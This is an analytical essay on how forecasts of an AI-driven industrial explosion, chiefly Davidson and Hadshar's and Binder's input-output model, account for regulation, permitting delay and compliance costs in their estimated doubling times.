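# How forecasts of an AI-driven industrial explosion treat regulation and legal delay

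## What these forecasts calculate and where the law can enter

An industrial explosion is self-reinforcing growth in physical production, in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. The term echoes "intelligence explosion", the older idea that AI systems could speed up the design of better AI systems. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a Forethought research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect the industrial version to start later and run more slowly, partly because a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. They and several other forecasters still think industry could eventually double in size about once a year, whereas the world economy now takes more than twenty years to double.

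The law also affects factories differently from software. A new plant needs a suitably zoned site, a grid connection and usually an environmental permit. It has to meet safety codes, and its neighbours can sue to stop it. Forecasters treat these obstacles very differently, and some leave them out.

### The core calculation

Davidson and Hadshar compare what a factory is worth with the value it adds each year. A factory worth $1 billion that produces $1 billion of new plant a year copies itself in one year. If it produces $500 million a year, the copy takes two years. The two factories then make two more in the same time, and the doubling continues as long as materials and energy last. The time each doubling takes is called the doubling time, and it is the main figure in most of this literature. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of roughly a year, leaving out regulation. The model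 in Binder (2026), *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also gives roughly a year. It uses input-output tables (official statistics of what each industry buys from every other) and sets approval time, the wait for permission to build, to zero.

When growth compounds continuously, the doubling time is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by the growth rate. Output doubles in 23 years at 3% a year, in 2.3 years at 30%, and in 0.69 years, or a little over eight months, at 100%. Year-on-year figures, which statistical offices publish, give somewhat longer doubling times at high rates. An economy that grows 30% year on year doubles in 2.6 years, and one that grows 100% doubles in one year. The billion-dollar factory takes a full year to double because its copy starts work only when complete. If each new machine started work as soon as it was built, the same productivity would give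 a doubling time of about eight months.

The usual threshold for "explosive" growth is 30% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, chose it because it is about ten times the current rate of world growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use the same figure but require output to exceed 130% of its highest previous level, so that a rebound after a crash does not count. Both definitions refer to gross world product, which is measured in money, whereas an industrial explosion is measured in physical quantities such as tons, kilowatt-hours and machines. The two measures can diverge. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the example of American farming, which became vastly more productive while shrinking to less than 1% of GDP. Binder does not try to convert his physical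 growth rates into GDP, because goods that machines make without workers would become too cheap for today's prices to mean much.

### Why workers block the loop today

Plant may be able to reproduce itself this quickly, but industry does not yet double every year or two, because somebody has to run the machines. A workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists gains almost nothing from an eleventh lathe. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic theory, that labour and capital are complements at present, so the scarcer of them limits output, and that labour, unlike capital, does not accumulate when output rises. Growth has therefore depended on making each worker more productive, which the developed world has managed at about 2% a year. This leaves little reason to build factories faster, and Binder estimates that Americans consume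 about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out plant.

Full automation is the assumption that AI and robots can do every task needed for production, so human labour no longer limits output. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest case, total output is then the sum of what machines make and what people make, and the productivity of machines, A, is "how many machines a machine can build per year". The stock of machines grows each year by A times the share of output that owners reinvest, less the share of machines that wears out. If A is 1, owners reinvest half of output, and a tenth of the stock wears out each year, the stock grows at 40% a year and doubles in about 21 months, even without new inventions.

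The argument needs less than full automation. Trammell and Korinek show that an economy can multiply its machines quickly if it has automated only the production of capital goods, even while consumer services still depend on people. If a few tasks still required people, labor would eventually limit growth again, but not at once. In Binder's example, humans must still do one task in twenty. Workers released from the other nineteen can move to that one, so production can grow twentyfold before labor runs short.

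In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) distinguish the technical ability of machines to reproduce from the ability of a machine economy to finance its own expansion. During automation, part of the investment may still come from wages, which automation can shrink. They use "breakaway" for the point at which saving from capital and artificial labour alone covers the investment that further automation requires. An economy might have robots that can build robots without reaching that point. Taxes and compliance costs would affect whether it does, since they lower what owners can save or raise what they must spend.

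### Four ways the law can act on the loop

Take again the firm whose $1 billion factory makes $1 billion of new plant a year. The law can act on it in four ways:

- It can add waiting time: the plans for the second factory sit in a permit office for eighteen months.
- It can add cost: a fire code raises the price of the second factory to $1.25 billion, and the first needs fifteen months to make it.
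- It can cap the quantity: a quota lets the firm add 20,000 robots a year when its lines could turn out 100,000.
- It can forbid: a statute outlaws factories without human staff, and the second one never opens.

Regulation that adds cost lengthens each doubling in proportion, so growth is slower but still exponential. A fixed yearly quota makes growth linear, and a quota that rises by a set percentage each year determines the doubling time. A ban stops growth only where it applies. More is lost by waiting when the rest of the economy grows faster. Money left idle for a year forgoes 3% growth in an economy like today's and a full doubling in one that doubles annually.

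How much money lies idle depends on the kind of delay. A firm can apply for its next permits while it is still building its current factory, so some of the approval time adds no delay. During construction lag, the time between committing materials to a plant and the plant producing, the steel and concrete already in place earn nothing. A single legal instrument can also work in several ways. A lawsuit may halt construction for eight months and then end in an expensive settlement, and a cap with tradable permits limits the total quantity while each firm faces a price.

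Some of the relevant law applies outside factories. Erdil and Besiroglu list three ways in which regulation could slow the economic effects of AI: restrictions or extra costs on large training runs, bans on using AI for certain work without adequate human supervision, and copyright rules that keep data out of training. Limits on training and data would take effect early, by delaying the AI that is supposed to run the robots. Their examples of supervision rules cover courtrooms and hospitals. Such rules could hold down GDP for a long time but barely slow the industrial loop, because expanding a machine economy requires few lawyers or doctors.

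Supervision rules on the factory floor, however, would make production depend on human workers again. If a law reserved one task in twenty for people, Binder's arithmetic would allow a little over four doublings before labour ran short again. He expects engineers to have automated the last awkward tasks by then, but they could not automate tasks that the law reserved for people.

### Five treatments of the law

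A forecaster can leave the law out, assume it imposes no constraints anywhere, assume it imposes none inside special zones, include its effects indirectly through historical data, or model it as a constraint. The forecasts that follow include examples of all five approaches.

The simplest approach is to leave regulation out of the calculation. Davidson and Hadshar include no term for permission of any kind. They mention regulation only in passing, as one thing that would affect how quickly firms could put human workers under AI direction. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave it out of their growth equations, but they later discuss it as one of nine objections and judge it "unlikely" to block explosive growth.

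Some forecasts openly assume that the law causes no delay anywhere, which is useful to a sceptical reader because the assumption is visible and anyone can change it. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* (2026) models advanced AI as "eliminating regulatory time entirely". MacAskill and Moorhouse also ignore permit delays, in a footnote. They put the lead time for power plants and high-tech factories at one to three years, and they suppose that automated factories can copy themselves in two years. If three-quarters of the factories are making more factories, the stock grows to 1.75 times its size every two years and doubles in about two and a half. They argue that permit delays can be left out because slow permitting would do very large economic and military damage, and because a single country that waived permits would soon hold most of the world's industry. The arithmetic follows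 from their assumptions, but this argument is a political prediction and needs a different kind of evidence.

A narrower assumption is that governments relax the rules only in special economic zones, where special rules replace some ordinary ones. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, includes such zones in its work. A forecast of this kind depends on what the zone brings in from outside. Robots in the zone may build around the clock, but if their copper and transformers come from elsewhere, ordinary permitting still delays the mines and factories that supply them.

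Historical data reflect some effects of law even when a forecast doesn't model them. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 2* (2026) checks its results against figures from the research group Epoch AI, which found doubling times of 10 to 16 months for mature categories of robot. Companies achieved those rates while subject to inspections and permits, so the figures already include some legal delay, though nobody can tell how much. They also reflect the rules that applied to those products at that time, so they are weak evidence about how soon a government would approve a new mine or power line. Binder's own model includes some effects of regulation too, even with approval time set to zero, because its tables record what American firms had spent on plant by 2017, including any equipment that regulations required.

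The last option is to include the law in the forecast as a constraint and calculate how much growth remains. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* does this in a scenario called Plan A, where governments agree to limit the growth of robots and computing power. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the terms, under which firms must hold a permit for each robot they add and the permits become the scarce item.

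### How fast production could grow, and how fast it will

Much of the disagreement over these forecasts comes from confusing how fast production could grow with how fast it will grow. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* (2026) addresses the first question. It calculates a maximum growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy with given production methods can expand if it reinvests all its output. Actual growth would be slower even without regulators. People consume some of the output, and by Binder's figures an economy that reinvests only half its output doubles every 20 months. Today's economy also makes too few machine tools and too many consumer services to grow at the maximum rate immediately, so the first doubling of energy production would take about four years. Legal delay would slow growth further.

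The forecasters mostly recognize that political choices could affect an industrial explosion. Davidson and Hadshar write that none of their phases is inevitable and that people may choose to stop. Binder says that regulations "will undoubtedly slow deployment", though he doubts that they could stop it, since some country would always allow the robots. Grilo (2026), introducing the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder's analyses show an explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This seems right about the input-output tables, which contain no information on what legislatures will do. It is less fair to Binder's essay, which makes political arguments that don't rely on the tables.

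Part 1 of Binder's series goes too far in holding that the standard economic prediction of slow growth amounts to a prediction that full automation will not happen, and so is "a claim about technology rather than economics". An economist could accept full automation and still expect slow growth because governments would restrict the factories. The opposite mistake is to treat evidence that power lines take years to approve as refuting a one-year doubling time, when that figure was conditional on the approvals.

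Erdil and Besiroglu try to predict how fast production will grow. They put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of the century at about even, and they name the intensity of regulation among their main uncertainties. The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction", so the plan's cap on robots reflects the group's view of how fast production should grow.

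## Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, which leaves regulation out

In *The Industrial Explosion* (May 2025), Davidson and Hadshar ask how fast production could grow. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and published the paper as a "rough research note", warning that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. They assume that AI can already do cognitive work cheaply, then estimate how long the world's robots would first take to double in number, how quickly that doubling time would shrink, and how short it could become.

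Davidson and Hadshar use "robot" to mean any machine that can do physical work. They expect a group of factories to reproduce collectively, with each making parts for the machines in the others, and don't expect a single robot to build a copy of itself.

### Three stages

In the stage Davidson and Hadshar call AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work but AI directs them. Phones or other sensors would let an AI system watch each worker and give advice in real time, and the pooled data would help it reorganise whole factories. Bringing average workers close to the best in their firms would roughly double output, and bringing average firms up to the best-run ones would roughly triple it. Office workers who move to manual jobs could double it again. Davidson and Hadshar multiply these gains to get twelve, which they round to about ten.

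That looks generous. The best firms probably owe part of their lead to hiring the best workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the same advantage twice. Doubling the manual workforce would also require as many office workers as there are manual workers, and worldwide there are far fewer. Whatever its size, the gain comes only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

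Demand for still more physical work would then fund fully autonomous robot factories, where machines could make more machines without people. Many of the early machines would be humanoid, since existing equipment suits human bodies, and more specialised designs would replace them later. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines build larger structures. Small organisms such as bacteria reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface area relative to their volume and so can absorb material faster. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect engineers to keep making the machines smaller.

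### What American factories could build

Davidson and Hadshar's main estimate of the initial doubling time starts from American manufacturing. In 2022 the sector used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added about $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that value were new physical capital, the sector would duplicate itself in about 2.1 years (5.4 divided by 2.6).

The published note contains two slips here, neither of which affects the results. It gives both amounts in the wrong unit, billions, but the ratio is unchanged. Its summary table also inverts the doubling time, defining it as value added divided by capital. That would give 0.48, the fraction of itself that the sector could build in a year. The table's entry for the humanoid robot is also inverted, but the worked examples divide the right way round.

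Davidson and Hadshar then adjust their two-year doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but they think this would lengthen it only slightly. They also admit that the ratio ignores wages, which are very roughly half the cost of producing capital goods. If robots cost as much as the workers they replaced, only $1.3 trillion a year would remain for expansion, and the doubling time would rise to a little over four years. They think round-the-clock operation would more than make up for this. Running three shifts instead of one would cut the doubling time from four years to about 1.4, though steelworks, refineries and chip plants already run day and night and would gain much less.

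The largest adjustment is for better management. The gains from better workers and better-run firms multiply to a factor of six, which Davidson and Hadshar cut to between two and four because new factories are hard to build quickly. Dividing 2.1 years by that factor gives between about six months and a year. Their answer of "roughly 1 year or less" therefore depends mostly on a judgement about how much superhuman managers could get out of existing kinds of machinery.

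The ratio also covers only manufacturing. The $5.4 trillion excludes power stations, mines and railways, which need more capital per dollar of output than most factories do. An economy that doubled its factories every year would have to expand these sectors too. Binder, whom Davidson and Hadshar thank for suggesting the approach, later used his input-output tables to include them.

### How soon a robot pays for itself

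The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot can work three times the hours, and with expert AI direction it might do twice as much per hour as the average worker, so its work would be worth about $240,000 a year. Humanoid robots cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to make. At $100,000, a robot would pay for itself in five months.

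Davidson and Hadshar consider this too simple, mainly because of factory costs. A robot's price today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the maker spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the robot stock is to double every year, the maker has to recover that cost within a year, so the charge rises tenfold. If the stock doubles every two years, the charge rises fivefold.

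They think robots could bear this at two years because a robot earns six times as much in that time as in five months. The correct multiple is 4.8, but their conclusion still holds because plant accounts for only part of the price. The robot would pay for itself in about 13 months if plant made up a fifth of the $100,000, about 19 months if it made up half, and about two years if it made up everything.

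Their other reason is speed. Building a factory currently takes one to two years, and doubling the robots every five months would mean building factories in weeks, about fifty times faster. They expect building that fast to be very expensive, if it is possible at all, but think the extra cost would be small if the robots doubled every two years.

The two corrections together raise the estimate from five months to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then suppose that half of a robot's cost today pays for human thinking, which AI would do almost for free, and this halves the estimate to about a year or less. The method holds the price of manual work at today's level, although millions of robots would push it down. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight than the manufacturing ratio.

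Construction time is a small factor in the manufacturing estimate, but in the robot estimate it is one of two reasons for rejecting the five-month figure. Anything that lengthens construction, including a legal requirement, therefore matters more to the robot estimate.

### About a year, or a few years

The note is inconsistent about its main result, the initial doubling time. In the body, Davidson and Hadshar put it "on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade". The appendix that figure comes from concludes that it is "a few years, rather than months or decades", shortly after arguing that real conditions would favour the shorter end of the range. Ten doublings, which multiply the stock about a thousandfold, take ten years if each takes one year and thirty if each takes three.

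The evidence from existing products fits the longer figure better. Davidson and Hadshar point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled roughly every two years when demand was strong, and that the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Like Epoch AI's robot figures, these rates already include some legal delay. The companies also had human workers, so the rates do not establish how fast automated factories would grow.

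One reason to expect a quick start is that firms could convert factories they already have, much as a car plant can switch models. Davidson and Hadshar count fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots ever made by 2025, so converting even a small share of existing industry could multiply that number several times. Kanchwala (2026), in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, describes a plant designed to make more than a tenth of that total in one year. Robots there assist with manufacturing, testing and storage, but the plant is still some way from running itself.

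### How the doubling time shrinks

Without improvements in technology, the growth rate would stay constant. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same effort produces twice as many, so the growth rate doubles and the doubling time halves. How often this happens depends on the experience curve, the rate at which a product's cost falls as its makers gain practice.

Davidson and Hadshar find no trustworthy estimate of how quickly robots get cheaper as production grows. Their only figure, from the investment firm ARK Invest, implies that costs halve with each doubling of production, but the firm does not provide the raw data, so they use figures from other sectors. Computing and other hardware industries needed 1 to 2.5 doublings of production to halve their costs, energy industries 2 to 10, and the economy as a whole about 3. Some of these figures, including the one for the whole economy,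 count doublings of cumulative research spending instead of production, so they apply to robots only if research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does. Davidson and Hadshar conclude from these figures that the robot stock would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to limit how far the industrial explosion could go on Earth. If 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet powered robots that used 100 watts each, about as much as a human body, the Earth could support 100 trillion of them, a billion times more than anyone has made. Their table starts with 100,000 robots and a doubling time of one year, and keeps the doubling time constant until enough doublings have passed to halve it.

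| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Doubling time at 100 trillion robots | Years until the doubling time falls below a week | Robots at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | less than a second | about 2 | 6 million |
| 3 | a few hours | about 6 | 26 billion |
| 5 | a few days | about 10 | 100 trillion |

Davidson and Hadshar use the calculated doubling time of under a second only to show that robots could replicate very fast before energy ran short. The figure is not credible as a forecast, and they take their upper limit on speed from biology instead. Bacteria can double in hours but are probably too simple to rebuild an economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days under ideal conditions. Rats, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks. A doubling time of days or weeks therefore seems to them a reasonable limit on how fast robots could multiply.

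The comparison with flies shows only that something with a brain can double in days, not that this is the fastest possible rate. It also doesn't show that an economy could double that fast, since flies eat food that other organisms have made, whereas a robot economy would have to expand its own mines and power supply. Davidson and Hadshar partly concede this, noting that any kind of capital with a poorer experience curve, such as infrastructure, could hold back the rest.

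A delay also matters more if growth accelerates. In Forethought's August 2025 follow-up, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson argues that growth would keep speeding up after full automation. A country that started a year late would then fall further behind the leader in relative terms, whereas under steady exponential growth the ratio between their economies would stay the same.

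### Where the law would enter

Davidson and Hadshar mention regulation only once, in passing, when discussing AI-directed human labour. That stage needs the least official permission because it takes place largely in existing buildings. Some laws would still apply, such as the European Union's AI Act, which treats AI systems as high-risk if they monitor workers or allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour. But autonomous factories would need land and thousands of grid connections and environmental permits, and Davidson and Hadshar mention none of these.

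Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that "human bottlenecks" might keep growth below its technical maximum. The phrase could cover planning inquiries as well as cautious company boards, but they don't estimate how large the effect would be, and none of their formulas includes human bottlenecks or approval time.

Davidson and Hadshar come closest to including the law in their calculation when they remark that a determined builder can finish even a hugely ambitious plant within twelve months. Their example is Tesla's plant in Shanghai, which had strong support from the city government. It shows how fast builders can work when the authorities want the factory, and its construction time excludes the months Tesla spent securing a site. The law also affects their argument about raw materials. They doubt that shortages would stop growth, because past economies found substitutes and improved their mining.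 But new mines need permits too, and these often take longer to get than permits for factories.

If approval took a year or more, the robot estimate would be affected first. It relies on new plants being ready soon enough for a two-year doubling time to carry little penalty, and a year of waiting on top of one to two years of building would use up that margin. The manufacturing ratio would stay the same, because permit delays don't change what a finished factory can produce. But the stock could not double in about a year through any expansion that had to wait for approval, though doubling in "a few years" might well remain possible. Conversions of existing plants would be affected least, because their sites already have zoning and power, so the delay would matter only after firms had run out of factories to convert.

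The later doubling times are much more sensitive to regulatory delay. An experience curve describes how cost falls with practice, and the data give no evidence that approval gets faster in the same way. A six-month review takes up half of a one-year doubling time, but it would span more than 26 doublings once the doubling time fell below a week. Regulation can even make costs rise with experience. American nuclear plants became more expensive during the 1970s as utilities built more of them, partly because safety rules tightened. A government could avoid much of the delay by approving a standard factory design once and allowing any number of copies, but each copy would still need a site. Land would eventually become the main problem. At the roughly 20% efficiency of today's solar panels, powering 100 trillion robots would take panels covering an area nearly as large as all the continents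 combined.

Davidson and Hadshar care about the speed of an industrial explosion because a fast one could give one nation a decisive military advantage and could let AI overthrow humanity sooner. Both risks depend on how quickly factories actually get built. Davidson and Hadshar can fairly say they were estimating what technology permits, but to assess these risks they need an estimate that accounts for the law.

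Davidson returned to the subject in January 2026 in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast conversation with MacAskill. The published outline lists the case for weekly doubling times and the limits set by natural resources, but not regulation. The closest topic is the suggestion that authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. That advantage could come from approving factories faster, but it could also come from forcing citizens to consume less and invest more.

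## Binder's input-output model, which sets approval time to zero

Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, models the whole American economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, whereas Davidson and Hadshar's main estimate covers only manufacturing. His data include much of what firms spend on complying with the law but not the time they spend waiting for permission, so a one-year doubling assumes that approvals take no time.

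### From purchase records to a growth rate

Each column of an input-output table lists what goes into a dollar of one industry's output. The column for aircraft makers, for example, includes aluminium, electronics, electricity and legal advice. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The Bureau of Economic Analysis now compiles the tables from a survey of firms that the Census Bureau runs every five years. Binder uses the 2017 tables, the most recent, and tracks 398 industries.

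A steelmaker needs a steelworks as well as ore and coal, so a list of purchases alone isn't enough to work out growth. Binder adds official statistics on the plant and equipment each industry holds per dollar of annual output, covering some 60 types of asset, from trucks to warehouses. He also includes how fast these assets wear out, typically 10–20% a year for equipment and 2–4% for structures.

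Each industry's output then has to cover what other industries use up, the replacement of worn-out plant, and new plant. Binder sets household consumption and exports to zero, so nothing else draws on it. If every industry grows at the same rate g, the balance is:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry. For each dollar of output, A gives the inputs used up, D the plant that wears out, and B the plant that has to be in place. Only one mix of industries keeps this balance with every output positive, and its g is the maximum growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this rate.

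An invented economy with two industries, one making materials and the other making machines, is enough to show the calculation:

- Each dollar of materials uses up 20 cents of materials and needs $1.50 of machines in place.
- Each dollar of machines uses up 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of machine parts, and needs 50 cents of machines in place.
- Machines wear out at 8% a year.

Suppose the machine makers produce $100 of machines a year and use $40 of materials. The materials industry then has to produce $50, because it uses $10 itself. Any more would pile up unused, and any less would leave the machine makers short. The materials industry holds $75 of machines and the machine makers hold $50, for a total stock of $125. Of the $100 of new machines, $10 goes into parts and $10 replaces what has worn out. The remaining $80 adds 64% to the stock each year, so the economy doubles in about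 13 months.

If every machine ran 40% longer, the two industries would need only $89 of machines to produce the same output, and the growth rate would rise to 0.93 a year. They would use as much material as before, because a ton of steel takes the same amount of ore however many hours the mill runs.

### The headline rates

Binder's real tables give a maximum growth rate of 0.61 a year, or a doubling time of 1.1 years, with plants running as they do now. Under emergency utilisation, where plants run around the clock with realistic downtime, the rate is 0.85 and the doubling time is about ten months. If every plant ran all 168 hours a week, the rate would be 1.38 and the economy would double in six months. Binder doesn't think that last case is attainable, since equipment has to cool and cutting tools wear out. He expects an automated economy to operate between it and emergency utilisation.

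These first figures treat labour as free. Binder then adds costs one at a time, and the growth rate falls at each step:

| Costs included (each row adds to those above) | Plants as used today | Emergency utilisation | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Twice the plant for mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
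| Construction and installation lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Robots and computing cost little next to the labour they replace. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot body that does the work of about four full-time employees. He uses the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation matches a human brain, which implies that a $425,000 share of a data centre replaces about 130 workers. If both costs were ten times higher, the emergency rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, for a doubling time of a year and a half. The computing estimate is the less certain of the two, because Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude and the tenfold increase covers only one.

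Poorer ore also has little effect on the emergency rate. Copper ore has fallen from about 2% metal in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that an economy ten times the present size would have to dig ore of about 0.15%, which takes a little over three times as much plant per ton of copper. But mines are a small part of the economy, so even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed twenty times as much plant, the emergency rate would drop only from 0.79 to 0.75.

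The same figures imply that expensive environmental rules for mines would barely slow growth, so long as the mines opened. A mine that never gets its permit is a more serious problem, because the model assumes that every industry needs a fixed amount of copper per unit of output, so copper output has to grow as fast as everything else. Binder expects most electrical uses to switch to aluminium if copper becomes scarce, but that would require new smelters, which also need permits.

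Oil and gas have a much larger effect. A tenfold rise in the plant needed to produce them would cut the emergency rate to 0.41. Binder also doubts that a fast-growing economy could keep burning fossil fuels. Quadrupling the economy would use up most of the oil, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. At projected 2030 costs, a fully electric economy would grow at 0.50 a year on nuclear power, doubling in about 17 months, or at 0.45 on solar power with four hours of battery storage, doubling in about 18 months. Binder has since agreed that four hours of storage is too little, so the solar growth rate is probably optimistic.

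The table does not fully reflect this. In its third row, doubling the plant for mining and fossil fuels is meant to cover both poorer ores and the switch to renewable energy, and the emergency rate falls only to 0.70, while the separate electrification results are far lower. A government that banned new coal and gas plants would therefore slow the modeled economy by much more than the summary figures show, even if it approved everything else immediately.

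The last row allows for consumption. Binder uses a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consuming goods now against having more later. With ordinary estimates of people's preferences, the planner reinvests between half of output and nearly all of it. The planner reinvests less if the future looks insecure, for which Binder mentions political instability as one reason. Investors who expected governments to ban or confiscate automated factories would presumably also invest less, so the prospect of such a law could slow growth before it passed.

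All these rates apply to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. In that mix, construction makes up almost a fifth of output, compared with under 5% today. Machinery rises from about 1% to 17%, and primary metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%. The sectors that would have to expand most therefore include some that need the most land, power and permits. In part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that an automated sector fed by investment from today's economy would approach the same long-run growth rate regardless of the size of the investment.

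### What the 2017 data already include

It seems safe to infer from how the statistics are compiled that Binder's tables include equipment bought to satisfy regulators. The Bureau of Economic Analysis counts a power station's scrubbers, a chemical works' treatment tanks and a warehouse's sprinklers as part of the plant. Firms that had to buy more of this equipment appear in the data as needing more plant per dollar of output, which lowers the model's growth rate.

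Suppose a fifth of the machines in the invented economy's materials industry were there only to control pollution. Without them, the industry would need $1.20 of machines per dollar of output instead of $1.50. The total stock would fall from $125 to $110, and the growth rate would rise from 0.64 to 0.74. The economy would double in 11 months instead of 13.

Other compliance costs mostly disappear. The model replaces labour with computing, including the engineers who file emissions reports and the lawyers who review contracts, and Binder estimates that machines would do a worker's job for roughly 8% of the current wage. The model would still count their offices and equipment. This is reasonable if one accepts full automation, because AI systems would make paperwork cheap. The model also leaves out taxes, which the official tables record as part of value added, because it counts only goods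 and services that production uses up. A tax on robots would therefore not change Binder's maximum rate, although Edhan and Hellman's argument about saving implies that it would reduce what the owners of machines could reinvest.

Binder also adds $7.1 trillion of public infrastructure, because private firms depend on highways, water systems and publicly owned power utilities. That raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion. If ownership patterns stayed the same, governments would own about a fifth of the capital that has to double every year or so. Public works need legislatures to approve funding and agencies to choose routes, and they often face the most litigation, but in the model they expand as readily as a private machine shop.

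American air-pollution rules let a plant avoid stricter requirements by accepting a limit on its hours, and many plants hold permits with such limits. Those plants would need new permits before they could run around the clock, so some of the gain from longer hours depends on regulators' consent. Moving from current use to emergency utilisation adds 0.24 a year to the free-labour rate, more than robots, computing and extra mining costs together take away at emergency utilisation.

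Comparisons between countries give a rough check on how much compliance costs matter. Using coarser data for 18 rich countries, Binder finds free-labour growth rates from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. He sets aside the United Kingdom and Ireland, whose much higher rates reflect problems in the data. The ranking doesn't follow any obvious order of regulatory strictness, since France is not known for light regulation. Differences in compliance costs between these countries are therefore probably too small to move the doubling time far from one to two years. But none of them is lightly regulated, and Binder could not find sufficiently detailed tables for developing countries.

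### Redesigning factories for robots

Part 1 keeps production methods as they were in 2017, when firms paid human wages and borrowed at low interest rates. In Part 3 Binder asks how much faster the economy could grow if it changed its methods without inventing anything new. He starts from an emergency growth rate of 0.68 a year, which accounts for robot costs and a separate construction time for each industry. He then estimates a maximum rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

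The change Binder trusts most is removing whatever firms need only because they employ people. Offices account for the largest savings. Lorries no longer need driver's cabs, factories no longer need locker rooms, and firms stop buying payroll and personnel services. This raises the growth rate to 0.88 per year, a doubling time of about nine and a half months. Binder also cuts some legal costs that Part 1 left in place, on the grounds that part of what firms spend on legal services deals with employment law.

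Better management adds less, a little over a tenth in a typical manufacturing industry. The best tenth of American plants produce at least 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, but Binder thinks AI managers could close only about a third of that gap, since the rest comes from factors such as location and pricing. Davidson and Hadshar's one-year doubling time depends on a far larger gain from management, but Binder gets a similar doubling time in Part 1 without any such gain, so the one-year figure is better supported than their adjustment would suggest.

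Another saving comes from building cheaper things that wear out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, output would grow more than a billionfold during the 30-year life of a machine, so the machine would be a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all of its useful life. Binder's estimates of how far engineers could take this came from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and are not based on measurements. He calls the individual figures ballpark estimates.

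Binder lists the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft among the reasons some equipment cannot become much cheaper, along with the weight that foundations must carry and the current that cables must conduct. This is a rare case in the series where a regulation limits what the model allows. He doesn't extend the point to buildings, although they provide about half of the gain from shorter-lived capital. Building codes set minimum standards for strength and fire resistance, and these usually apply whether the owner wants the building for fifty years or five. Some of the standards would make less sense in a factory without people, but a local authority would have to agree to change them.

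The last change is to use more labour and less machinery, since robots would make labour cheap. Binder warns against taking the size of this effect too seriously, because economists have measured how firms respond to small changes in wages and he has to extend their results to a fall of more than 90%. All four changes together give a growth rate of 1.28 to 1.41 a year, or a doubling time of six to six and a half months.

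### Methods from 1947

Binder calculates that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947, when American input-output tables begin. He attributes the fall to firms replacing workers with machinery. This raised output per worker, but it also raised the amount of plant needed for each dollar of output, and once robots do the work, only the plant limits growth. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery would then be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five workers and a lot of machinery.

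To find out how much older production methods could help, Binder treats the economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as islands that trade with each other. Only the 2017 island can make robots and computers. He identifies 97 industries whose products have changed little enough to compare across at least some of the years, and a computer program picks the cheapest source for each product. Each island has to provide its own construction, business services and the like, so an industry that adopts the methods of 1947 also takes on the legal costs of 1947. In Binder's example, a 1972 aluminium smelter comes with 1972 construction and 1972 law firms.

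Binder does not discuss whether the old methods would be legal today, but some probably would not be. In 1970 Congress gave the federal government real power over industrial air pollution and passed the main workplace-safety law. The factories described in the 1947 and 1963 tables did not have to comply with either law. In October 1948 smog from a zinc works and a steel mill killed about twenty people in Donora, Pennsylvania. A firm that proposed a zinc works of that kind today would have no realistic chance of getting an American permit.

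The industries fit this suspicion fairly well. Binder reports that the program mostly chooses methods from the oldest years for heavy industrial goods, and heavy industry is where the pollution rules of the 1970s cost most. He adjusts the older methods for robots and round-the-clock operation but doesn't add modern pollution controls. Machinery is less of a concern because the program mostly uses 1987 methods for it, and the main laws were in force by then. The 1972 methods contribute little.

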